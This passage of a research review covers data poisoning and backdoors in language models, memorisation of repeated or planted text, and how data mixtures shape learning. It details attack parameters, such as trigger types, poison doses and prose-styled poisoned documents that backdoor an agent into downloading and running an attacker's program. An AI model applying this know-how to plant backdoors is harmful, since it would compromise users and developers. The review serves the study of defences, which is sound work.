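The threshold fits the earlier results well. For denial of service, Zhang and colleagues found clear effects with one million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. The attack by Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with 100 documents, or roughly 170,000 tokens. The agreement is approximate because the two teams wrote their poisoned documents differently and only Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after post-training.

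### How densely the poison is packed

Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints (saved states) from throughout training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They did not test compliance with harmful requests here because a base model will often continue harmful text anyway. A backdoor that causes such compliance becomes visible only after safety training has taught the model to refuse.

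The team varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10, 25 or 50 per cent) and how often poisoned batches appeared (every update, every second update or every fifth). For a given share, the attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on and hardly at all on how often poisoned batches appeared. When the share was higher, the model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate.

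Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Putting more poisoned examples into one batch uses them up without adding updates. The optimiser may also contribute, because methods such as AdamW rescale each update, so doubling the poison in a batch does not double the distance that the parameters move. Either explanation would mean that the effect depends on how the poisoned documents are spread across batches as well as on their number. The spread hardly matters for 250 documents scattered over a whole corpus, because few of them will share a batch.

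### What clean training removes

Once the German backdoor worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 updates, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it. In one case the rate fell faster at first than in another, but was higher after 3,000 updates. With only three success-rate curves, they drew no general rule about what makes a backdoor last.

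The researchers also tested whether a model becomes harder to poison as it sees more clean data. They took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and just before the end, and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned text at the same low learning rate. All three learned the backdoor within four batches, so the amount of earlier clean training made no visible difference.

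They then trained the last checkpoint on five poisoned batches followed by clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates. Early on, the model also switched to German after strings that only resembled the trigger, but clean training soon removed most of these mistakes. Clean data thus made the backdoor more precise, and so harder to discover by chance, before weakening it much.

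This decay limits what the 72 pretraining runs show. Their poisoned documents were spread at random through the whole corpus, so the model kept training on new ones while clean text weakened the effect of earlier ones. If the same 250 documents all appeared at the start of a long run, the backdoor might be much weaker by the end.

Souly and colleagues also tested a simple imitation of safety training on models with the German backdoor. They trained the models on up to 2,000 German questions with English answers, which taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that they had poisoned by fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30 per cent. For the Pythia model, the rate fell almost to zero, whether or not they had first taught the model to follow instructions. This test favours the defender, because a real developer would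 not know which behaviour to train against.

### Clean data, position and learning rate in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data over a much wider range. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a released chat model, to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In a similar experiment with the German backdoor, the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

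The researchers searched for equations that fitted these results. For the Llama model they obtained

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. According to this equation, a success rate of 80 per cent takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. The required number is therefore nearly constant but does grow slightly. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data or to the search can produce a different equation, so it should not be extended to corpora of trillions of tokens.

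The position of the poison made much more difference than the amount of clean data, and its effect depended on the learning rate:

| Position of the poisoned examples | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falling to a low value |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Most effective | Most effective |
| All at the beginning | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| All at the end | Effective with about 100 or more | Ineffective |

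The results in the table match the erosion calculation in the previous section, both for poison at the beginning and for the last examples under a falling learning rate. When the poison came first, further training on 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Attacks also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning-rate setting to a sixteenth.

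One result does not fit this account. With a constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples at the beginning left some trace of the backdoor after clean fine-tuning, but 20 at the end had no effect. The model needed fewer poisoned examples at the end to learn the backdoor if it had first seen 1,000 clean examples instead of 10,000. Souly and colleagues suppose that clean fine-tuning makes the planted behaviour harder to learn, but they have no good explanation for why. The Pythia checkpoints showed no such resistance, but they were trained on far more poisoned data in a few batches, which could have hidden a small effect.

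### A backdoor that survives the training of an agent

Gibberish and a change of language are easy to measure, but most attackers would have other goals. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in an agent that operates a computer through text commands. They tried to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server whenever it met a trigger. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

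Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1 per cent poison at random positions. They then trained each model to act as an agent, using only clean data. They started with supervised fine-tuning on over 140,000 examples, about half of which involved using a command line, then did preference training for safety and finally reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

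They compared two types of trigger. The first is a rare string that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker must place it where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The second is an ordinary file path that contains a particular company's name. Such a path can appear in a user's own request, so the attacker need not do anything after the model's release.

The poisoned documents also came in two designs. Some showed the behaviour in an invented chat between a user and an agent, while others stated it as a rule in prose styled like technical documents, such as manuals and change logs.

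The tests used about 1,000 new requests for each trigger, with 32 tries per request. The following results are for the prose design after all post-training, with ranges from three training runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | Requests with at least one success in 32 tries | Range across runs | Success per single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
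| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

Control tests link the behaviour to the poisoned data. Clean models never produced the command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of tries when the request contained no trigger. Poisoned models of 4 billion parameters scored 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks after pretraining, almost the same as the 58.3 per cent for clean models of that size.

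Measuring whether a request succeeds at least once in 32 tries suits an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger. The last column shows the risk to a single user, which is still about one in two for the largest model with the file-path trigger. With the rare string, successes cluster on a few requests. If every request had the same 1.8 per cent chance, about 44 per cent would succeed at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5 per cent did.

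Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and in one sense made it usable. Before post-training, the 4-billion-parameter models produced the command for only 30.2 per cent of requests with the file-path trigger, with a range of 1.3 to 85 per cent across the three runs. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 92 per cent. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model has not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the rate little.

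The backdoor also worked on file paths that did not appear in the planted documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the success rate for the largest model was 92.0 per cent with new paths and 92.2 per cent with paths from the planted documents. The model had learned to respond to a general pattern instead of a list of specific paths, so a developer could not remove the trigger by blocking the exact paths found in a poisoned document.

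### Rules in prose and examples in chats

Prose was much more effective than demonstrations. With prose, the 4-billion-parameter models produced the command for 92.7 per cent of requests with the file-path trigger and 10.5 per cent with the rare string, compared with 3.2 and 0.0 per cent with demonstrations. Prose that looks like a technical manual is also harder to filter out than an invented transcript.

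Hu and colleagues propose that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean chats later overwrite. Prose might instead teach something closer to a fact about which action a situation calls for, which training in tool use does not contradict. The idea is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. The two sets of documents also differed in variety. Both used the same 10,000 topics, but the prose set had 50 styles and the chat set had 20, which gives up to 500,000 combinations of topic and style for prose and 200,000 for chats. The greater variety of the prose could account for part of the difference in results.

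Demonstrations can be effective. Zhang and colleagues used imitation chats in all four of their attacks, and three survived post-training. Repeating a prompt or producing gibberish may transfer between chat formats more easily than producing an exact command in an agent's format.

### Does the figure of 250 documents apply to agents?

Hu and colleagues planted far more than 250 documents. In their tests with less poison, 2,500 documents made up 0.0005 per cent of the corpus, so 0.1 per cent corresponds to about 500,000 documents. Their own lower-dose results show how much the attack depends on this volume. The table lists single training runs with the prose design, measured after all post-training and again as at least one success in 32 tries:

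| Trigger | Parameters | Corpus in tokens | Planted documents | Share of tokens | Requests with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
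| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 100 billion | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |

Four other runs with 250 documents, covering the two smaller models and both triggers, also produced no successes. The claim that 250 documents are enough therefore holds for gibberish in models without post-training, but not for this command in a finished agent.

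Document length does not explain the difference. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens and Souly and colleagues' averaged 1,680, so 2,500 of the shorter documents contain slightly more text than 250 of the longer ones. Yet the longer documents reliably produced gibberish, while the shorter ones produced the command for at most 1.4 per cent of requests. Producing the command is more demanding, since the model must reproduce it exactly in a suitable context. The behaviour must also survive post-training, which Souly and colleagues' 72 models never went through. No experiment has yet varied these two factors separately.

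These results also do not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters for the agent. The main experiment used the same corpus size and the same amount of poison for every model size, so neither number nor share varied. This design isolates the effect of model size, and the average success rate rose with size for both triggers. For the rare string, however, the ranges of neighbouring sizes overlap. Zhang and colleagues, who also kept the corpus size fixed, saw a clear increase with model size only for context extraction.

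The additional runs did vary the corpus, but results differ too much between runs by chance to draw a firm conclusion. With 50,000 harmful documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 per cent as the models and their corpora grew. These rates would be similar if only the number of harmful documents mattered, and would fall steadily if only their share of the corpus mattered. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also had a higher success rate with 50,000 harmful documents in a smaller corpus than in any of the three runs at that model size with about 500,000. The result of 1.4 per cent with 2,500 documents also comes from a single run, although the same model never produced the command on those tasks without the trigger.

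All four studies inserted the poison directly into the training data, so they assume that an attacker could get it through a web crawl and the developer's filters. None of them included a midtraining stage. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in much larger models, because attack success was still rising at 4 billion parameters. However, they are extrapolating from three model sizes, and their main experiment did not vary the amount of clean data, which is usually much greater for larger models.

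## What models memorise from repeated and planted text

The poisoning experiments tested whether a model had learned a behaviour from planted documents, not whether it could reproduce them. Memorisation studies measure how much of a text the finished model retains. Some researchers plant the text themselves, and others look for passages that already occur many times in a corpus. Their results matter for privacy and copyright, and for whether more clean data protects a model against a fixed amount of harmful text. On that last question, they seem to contradict the poisoning experiments.

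### How to measure memorisation

The result of an exact-continuation test depends on how much text the prompt supplies. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a passage as extractable with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the k tokens before it in the training data. The model picks the most probable token at each step. For example, if a model completes "My phone number is" with the number from its training data, that number is extractable with four words of context.

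Loss is a more sensitive measure of memorisation than whether a model can reproduce a passage, because training on the passage can lower its loss even if the model cannot reproduce any of the text. Researchers can also compare the loss on several candidates, such as two paraphrases of a headline, only one of which was in the training data, and count the candidate with the lowest loss as the model's choice. To test recall, they prompt the model for a single detail, such as an e-mail address.

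These measures can give different results for the same model. Wei and colleagues planted passages from recent Wikipedia articles in the training data of their Hubble models. In a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a passage made a statistically significant difference to the model's loss on it. The exact-continuation test, which gave the model 50 tokens and required the next 100, showed a difference only at 16 copies or more. The gap is unsurprising because a single wrong token fails the test. If planting a passage raised the chance of getting each token right from 50 to 95 per cent, the model would get all 100 right in only 0.6 per cent of cases, assuming independent errors.

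The prompt also affects the result. Each invented biography in Hubble ended with a random identifier of letters and digits. The models could reproduce it when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but not when it contained only the person's name. The method of choosing tokens may matter too. Carlini and colleagues extracted only slightly more text when they searched more widely for likely continuations, but Xiong and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which random sampling nearly doubled the risk of leakage. A model may therefore have memorised text that a particular test fails to extract.

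### Copies, model size and prompt length

In 2021, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues trained models on a corpus and on a version of it with exact and near duplicates removed. According to Xiong and colleagues, the models trained on the original corpus produced ten times as many memorised tokens. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models seldom memorise passages with few copies in the training data, and that the rate at which they output memorised passages rises more than proportionally with the number of copies. Even so, their models produced repeated passages much less often than random sampling from the training data would have.

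These results made deduplication a standard recommendation. Removing duplicates lowers both the number of copies and their share of the corpus, so the results do not show which of the two matters.

Carlini and colleagues measured memorisation in GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Its training corpus, the Pile, is public, so they could look up how often each passage occurred. They gave the models the beginnings of training passages and checked whether the next 50 tokens came out exactly. Extraction increased with three factors:

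- A tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share by 19 percentage points.
- The extractable share rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, over a range from 2 to 900.
- With 50 tokens of prompt, the largest model reproduced 33 per cent of the passages, and with 450 tokens it reproduced 65 per cent.

The percentages are high because the sample deliberately over-represented repeated passages. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the largest model memorised at least 1 per cent of the whole corpus.

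This was an observational study, so passages with many copies may also have been easier to predict. Carlini and colleagues checked for this by giving the same prompts to GPT-2 models, trained on a different web corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. Predictability therefore explains only a small part of the result. Some passages could be extracted after only a few copies, so Carlini and colleagues concluded that deduplication cannot prevent all leakage.

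Repetition can also reduce a model's general ability. According to Wei and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues reported in 2022 that performance can fall considerably when repeated data makes up more than 3 per cent of the corpus, as it did in their experiments. Developers therefore have a reason to deduplicate even a corpus that contains nothing private.

### Planting text at random in Hubble

Hubble uses random assignment to separate the effect of repetition from that of wording. Its eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training data (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data (with and without planted text).

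The planted texts represent three risks. Passages from books and articles stand for copyrighted material, biographies and chats for private information, and published benchmark questions for test answers that leak into training data. Each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. A program inserted each copy whole between two ordinary documents, with at most one planted text per training sequence. The base corpus had already been deduplicated, and the team removed another 7,540 documents that overlapped with the planted texts, so that the copy counts would be accurate.

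The planted texts totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger one. Models trained with and without them scored about the same on general benchmarks. Wei and colleagues also trained three smaller models, each with only one category of planted text. These models gave the same results as the model trained on all three categories, so the categories did not noticeably interfere with each other.

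The smaller corpus was the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one, which had 500 billion. Both contained the same number of copies of each planted text, so the texts were diluted fivefold in the larger corpus. On nearly all tasks, models trained on the larger corpus memorised the planted texts less well. Wei and colleagues conclude that the frequency of a text relative to the size of the corpus determines how well a model memorises it.

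In the longer run, the repeated text made up a smaller share of the training data, its copies were further apart, and the model had more updates after the last copy in which to forget it. A text with 16 copies appeared about once every 3,000 updates in the shorter run and about once every 14,900 in the longer one. The result shows that additional clean training weakens memorisation, but not which of these changes is responsible. The erosion calculation earlier in the report would predict the same result from the longer gaps alone.

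The next table shows how model size and the number of copies affect memorisation when the corpus stays the same. It gives the probability that a randomly chosen planted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text of the same kind that was left out of the training data. A score of 0.5 means loss does not distinguish the two, and 1 means the planted text always has the lower loss. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens.

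| Copies | Book passages, 1 billion parameters | Book passages, 8 billion | Biographies, 1 billion | Biographies, 8 billion | Benchmark questions, 1 billion | Benchmark questions, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
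| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model needed roughly a quarter as many copies as the smaller model to reach the same score. For book passages, it scored the same with 16 copies as the smaller model did with 64. A model that had never trained on the planted texts scored between 0.46 and 0.55 in the same comparisons, so the results for single copies are close to chance.

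Other measures can nevertheless detect the effect of a single copy. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single planted copy of a benchmark question and its answer raised accuracy on that question for three of the benchmarks. The models rarely improved on other questions from the same benchmark. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, they did worse on reworded questions with the opposite answer than on questions they had not seen, so they had learned the answer without the reasoning behind it.

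Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, found a similar effect of model size when they changed the training loss instead of the data. Their loss rewards confident predictions of the training text more strongly. Strengthening this reward raised accuracy on planted benchmark questions in all six models, about twice as steeply in the largest as in the smallest. Accuracy on other questions barely changed.

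### When in training the text appears

To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The planted texts appeared in only one half or one quarter of each model's training. When they appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not retained them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model retained more of them than the model trained with them throughout.

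The team used checkpoints from these runs to track memorisation of passages with 256 copies in the four models where the texts appeared in only one quarter of training. In each model, memorisation rose while copies kept appearing, peaked once they ended, and then declined. Even 256 copies were not enough for lasting memorisation if a long stretch of other text followed.

The model that saw the texts throughout training differs from the single-quarter models in how closely the copies were spaced, as well as in recency. Packing all copies into one quarter places them four times closer together, so the model has less time to forget each copy before it sees the next. But the first-quarter and last-quarter runs had equally dense copies and opposite results, so recency must explain most of the difference between those two runs. The learning rate was also higher in the first quarter, which should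 have helped the model memorise the early texts.

Results from poisoning experiments partly match this. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, early poison also mostly lost its effect, but when the learning rate fell to a low value, poison added at the very end had little effect too. In Hubble, texts added in the last quarter of training had the most effect. That quarter lasted 12,000 updates, and the learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, so the texts could still affect the model.

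Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training, which assumes that a model that fails memorisation tests has lost the information. Xiong and colleagues cast some doubt on this assumption with an attack that uses targeted fine-tuning to make a model reveal personal data from pretraining that it would not otherwise produce.

### Wording, redundancy and near-duplicates

Models memorise some passages from fewer copies than others. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, compared simple and complex passages in the GPT-Neo models. The measure of complexity was intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent directions are needed to describe how a passage's words vary in another model's internal representation. A passage of legal boilerplate scored about 2, and a description of an African lake about 9. Among passages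 with fewer than ten copies, GPT-Neo memorised the complex ones less often. Above 100 copies, complexity made almost no difference. A private record with unusual content may therefore be fairly safe when it appears once or twice, but lose that protection when a website repeats it on every page.

The effect of redundancy within a passage on memorisation is less clear. Redundancy here means that some words are predictable from others, not that the corpus contains several copies. *Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) concludes that more redundant text is easier to memorise, yet reports that about 79 per cent of the passages memorised by Pythia models had low redundancy. Its result on prompts is more useful. Inserting, deleting, replacing or shuffling tokens in the prompt reduced the overlap between the model's output and the original text by 0.6 for memorised passages, on a scale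 from 0 to 1. The reduction was only 0.01 for other passages, but these had little overlap to begin with.

Arnold notes, citing Lee and colleagues, that near-duplicates account for most of the memorised content in large corpora, although his own study counted only exact copies. Removing exact copies leaves these near-duplicates in place, along with pages that express the same fact in different words.

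To test what a model learns from such pages, Wei and colleagues replaced the exact copies of each biography with paraphrases. They trained one model of each size on 100 billion tokens that included these paraphrases. Given the whole biography except for one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right detail from a list in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent after training on exact copies. Given only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies that were repeated many times. Training on paraphrases seems to link a fact more firmly to the person and less firmly to the surrounding words than training on exact copies does.

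The same method failed for MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. After training on paraphrased questions and answers, both models did no better than guessing on the originals. They may have lacked the ability to use what they had learned, since an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens without planted text scored only 28 per cent, and guessing scores 25 per cent.

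Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that variety helps a model learn facts. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained existing models on mixtures of 95 per cent web text and 5 per cent documents about invented events, written in common styles such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopaedia entries. Models trained on these documents improved more at answering questions about the events than models trained on structured lists of the same facts. However, the set of lists was smaller, so the models saw each list more often. The difference could therefore be due to variety, repetition or both.

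For privacy, these results mean that deduplication can stop a model from reciting a page but leave it able to state what the page said. The same effect may have helped Hu and colleagues, who backdoored an agent by planting a rule written in up to 50 styles of prose.

### How much a model can store

Limited storage may be one reason why more data weakens memorisation. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation in bits. A model that assigns a text x the probability p(x) allows a program to compress it to about −log₂ p(x) bits. The number of bits that a trained model has memorised about x is therefore

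max(0, log₂ p_trained(x) − log₂ p_reference(x))

The reference model represents general knowledge of the language. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on much more data. Suppose the reference model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 1/16, so that encoding the passage takes 200 bits. If the model being studied gives each token a probability of 1/2, encoding the passage takes 50 bits, and that model has memorised 150 bits about it.

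One study measured how much small models can memorise by training them on strings of random tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. As the dataset grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

With ordinary text, models at first memorised individual passages. Once the data exceeded their capacity, they memorised less about each passage and relied more on general patterns. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. They predict that most modern language models have trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average passage was in the training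 set. Hubble's near-chance results for passages that appeared only once fit this prediction.

Capacity might also explain the effect of dilution. By the same estimate, Hubble's larger models had about 0.3 bits of storage per training token with the smaller corpus and 0.06 with the larger one. This is a conjecture, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity with random strings, not with repeated passages in a large corpus. Capacity also doesn't explain why it matters so much when a text appears in training if the corpus stays the same size.

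### Why dilution weakens memorisation but not backdoors

Wei and colleagues and Souly and colleagues both planted fixed numbers of documents in corpora of different sizes, but reached different conclusions. Their experiments overlap in important respects:

| | Hubble | Pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Many separate texts, each with 1 to 256 copies | 100 to 500 documents that teach one rule |
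| Largest increase in data at a fixed model size | Fivefold | Fourfold |
| Training tokens per parameter | About 12 to 60 for the larger models, 80 to 420 for the smaller | 10 to 40 |
| Main measures | Loss, choice between candidates and recall of details | Gibberish after the trigger |
| Effect of more clean data | Weaker memorisation | Little change |

The ranges of clean data are too similar to account for the disagreement alone. Differences in what the models had to learn may explain more. The poisoned documents all taught the same simple rule, so each one reinforced the others, whereas a Hubble model had to learn every text separately. Reproducing a 200-token passage requires hundreds of bits of information, far more than producing gibberish after a particular string.

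However, dilution also weakened the Hubble models' preference between two paraphrases, and a model can have such a preference without storing a whole passage. The amount of information to be stored is therefore not a complete explanation. Neither team tested that explanation by planting both a rule and separate passages in the same models. The paraphrase runs come closest, since many different documents taught the same fact, but Wei and colleagues trained these models on only one amount of data.

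Competition from similar clean text is another possibility. Training on clean text rarely changes how a model responds to a nonsense trigger, but it keeps changing the model's predictions for the common words in book passages. In the toy model earlier in this report, this difference determines whether the number of documents or their share of the training data matters.

Existing results give this explanation little support, though they do not test it directly. Wei and colleagues expected models to memorise popular books better than little-read ones because people discuss them more online. They found no noticeable difference in the smaller models, while the larger ones memorised popular books slightly better. The related text therefore did not weaken memorisation, but discussion of a book may not compete with its exact wording. Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor triggered by ordinary-looking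 file paths was far more successful than one triggered by a rare string. If competition from clean text were the main factor, the rare string should have done better.

A third possible explanation is model size. Hubble's dilution comparison kept it fixed, but in Souly and colleagues' main comparison, larger models may have offset the effect of more clean data. The Hubble scores above suggest how much model size could matter, since a model roughly seven times larger needed about a quarter as many copies. Capacity per training token also stays constant as models grow if they train on 20 tokens per parameter, at about 0.18 bits by Morris and colleagues' estimate.

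However, Souly and colleagues' attacks also worked about equally well when only the amount of clean data changed, fourfold in pretraining and a hundredfold in fine-tuning. Larger models may have helped keep the required number of documents constant in the main comparison, but model size cannot explain these results.

Finally, a measure can hide dilution when the effect is very strong. With 256 copies, loss identifies nearly every planted text in Hubble at both model sizes, so testing only this number would show no effect of model size. Similarly, a backdoor could weaken and still count as a success. But Souly and colleagues also tested 100 documents, which were too few to create a backdoor at any model size, and their fine-tuning experiments measured success rates that changed gradually. These results are consistent with some dilution, but not with the required number of documents growing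 in proportion to the corpus.

The difference between a shared rule and separate texts is the most plausible explanation so far, but these experiments did not test it. A direct test would plant a trigger rule, a fact stated in many wordings, and exact copies of passages in the same corpus, then vary the amount of clean data by much more than a factor of five while keeping model size fixed. It would also need to try several copy counts near the point where each effect first appears, because dilution is hard to detect when a model has learned a text either perfectly or not at all.

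## How the data mixture changes skills, knowledge and robustness

The composition of a corpus can determine what a model learns, even when no one has planted documents in it. In some experiments, whether a model acquired an ability depended only on the proportions or arrangement of harmless data.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. For example, a user can show a model some e-mails sorted into categories the user invented, and the model can then sort the next one. Nobody had designed the training of early large language models to produce this ability. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested whether it comes from the statistics of the training data.

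Natural text is bursty, meaning words occur in clusters. The word "glacier" is rare overall, but a page that contains it once will probably contain it again. Text also has a few very common words and many rare ones.

To vary these properties separately, Chan and colleagues used pictures of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on sequences of eight characters with numerical labels, followed by a ninth character whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In bursty sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight. In the other sequences, all characters were chosen at random.

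The model could therefore solve a bursty sequence either by remembering the character's label or by looking it up among the examples. Two tests separated these strategies. One used new characters with randomly assigned labels, which the model could only find by looking at the examples. The other tested memory alone by using familiar characters that did not appear among the examples.

When more of the training sequences were bursty, the model got better at the first test and worse at the second. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many rare characters.

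All characters were equally common in these experiments. Chan and colleagues then made the frequency of the x-th most common character proportional to 1/x^α. At α = 1, which is close to the value for natural languages, the model did well at in-context learning and remembered the ten most common characters. At α = 0 it remembered none, and at values above 1 it lost the ability to learn in context. It did not remember the rare characters at any value.

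Data was not the only factor, because recurrent networks, an older design, never learned from the examples even with the same data and number of parameters. The experiments also used small models that predicted a single label per sequence, so it is plausible but unproven that burstiness explains in-context learning in large language models. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) summarises this research more cautiously, stating that without these properties, in-context learning appears after much more training or not at all.

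### A threshold for factual knowledge

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found similarly abrupt effects on factual knowledge. They trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and web pages. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, in varied wording. They counted a fact as learned if the model could complete a sentence about the person with exactly the right detail.

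A model of 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies in the mixture, learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25 per cent of the data. Its accuracy rose steadily only once their share exceeded 30 per cent. For a model of 410 million parameters trained with 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from close to zero at a 30 per cent share to 80 per cent at a 40 per cent share. There was a similar threshold in model size when the share was fixed.

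More repetition did not make up for a low share of biographies in the training data. At 20 per cent, the smaller model still scored near zero after 16 times as much training, although it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Unlike in the poisoning experiments, the number of copies did not determine the result.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited capacity. They treat a fully trained model as one that uses each bit of storage where it lowers the total loss most. Suppose biographies make up a share r of the data and each fact has a frequency p within them. Storing one more bit about a fact lowers the total loss by r × p. Storing one more bit about web text lowers it by (1 − r) × w, where w is the reduction in loss on web text alone. Facts are worth storing only if

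r × p > (1 − r) × w

For a numerical case, take a million equally common facts, so that p is one millionth, and let w be a quarter of a millionth. The results at three shares are:

| Share of biographies | Gain per bit spent on facts, in millionths | Gain per bit spent on web text, in millionths | Better use of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.225 | Web text |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | Equal |
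| 30% | 0.30 | 0.175 | Facts |

The change is abrupt because all the facts are equally common and become worth storing at the same point. In real collections, some facts are much more common than others, so a model's overall score on them may rise smoothly even if each fact has its own threshold.

The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as models grow, because a larger model has already stored the most useful patterns in web text and gains less from storing more. If the loss on web text follows C + A × M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity, this threshold frequency is proportional to M^(−(α+1)). Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. They observed 1.152, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

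They also looked for this pattern in three families of released models, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact occurs in training data. Larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects than smaller ones could, and the relationship roughly followed a power law. This evidence is weaker because page views are an imperfect measure of frequency and the models' developers had not varied the training data to test for the pattern.

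The theory implies that discarding data can increase what a model learns. The 410-million-parameter model scored near zero when trained on all 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up as much as 30 per cent of the training data. When Gu and colleagues kept a random half of the biographies, accuracy rose to 37 per cent, because each remaining biography came up more often. Keeping 62.5 per cent left accuracy near zero.

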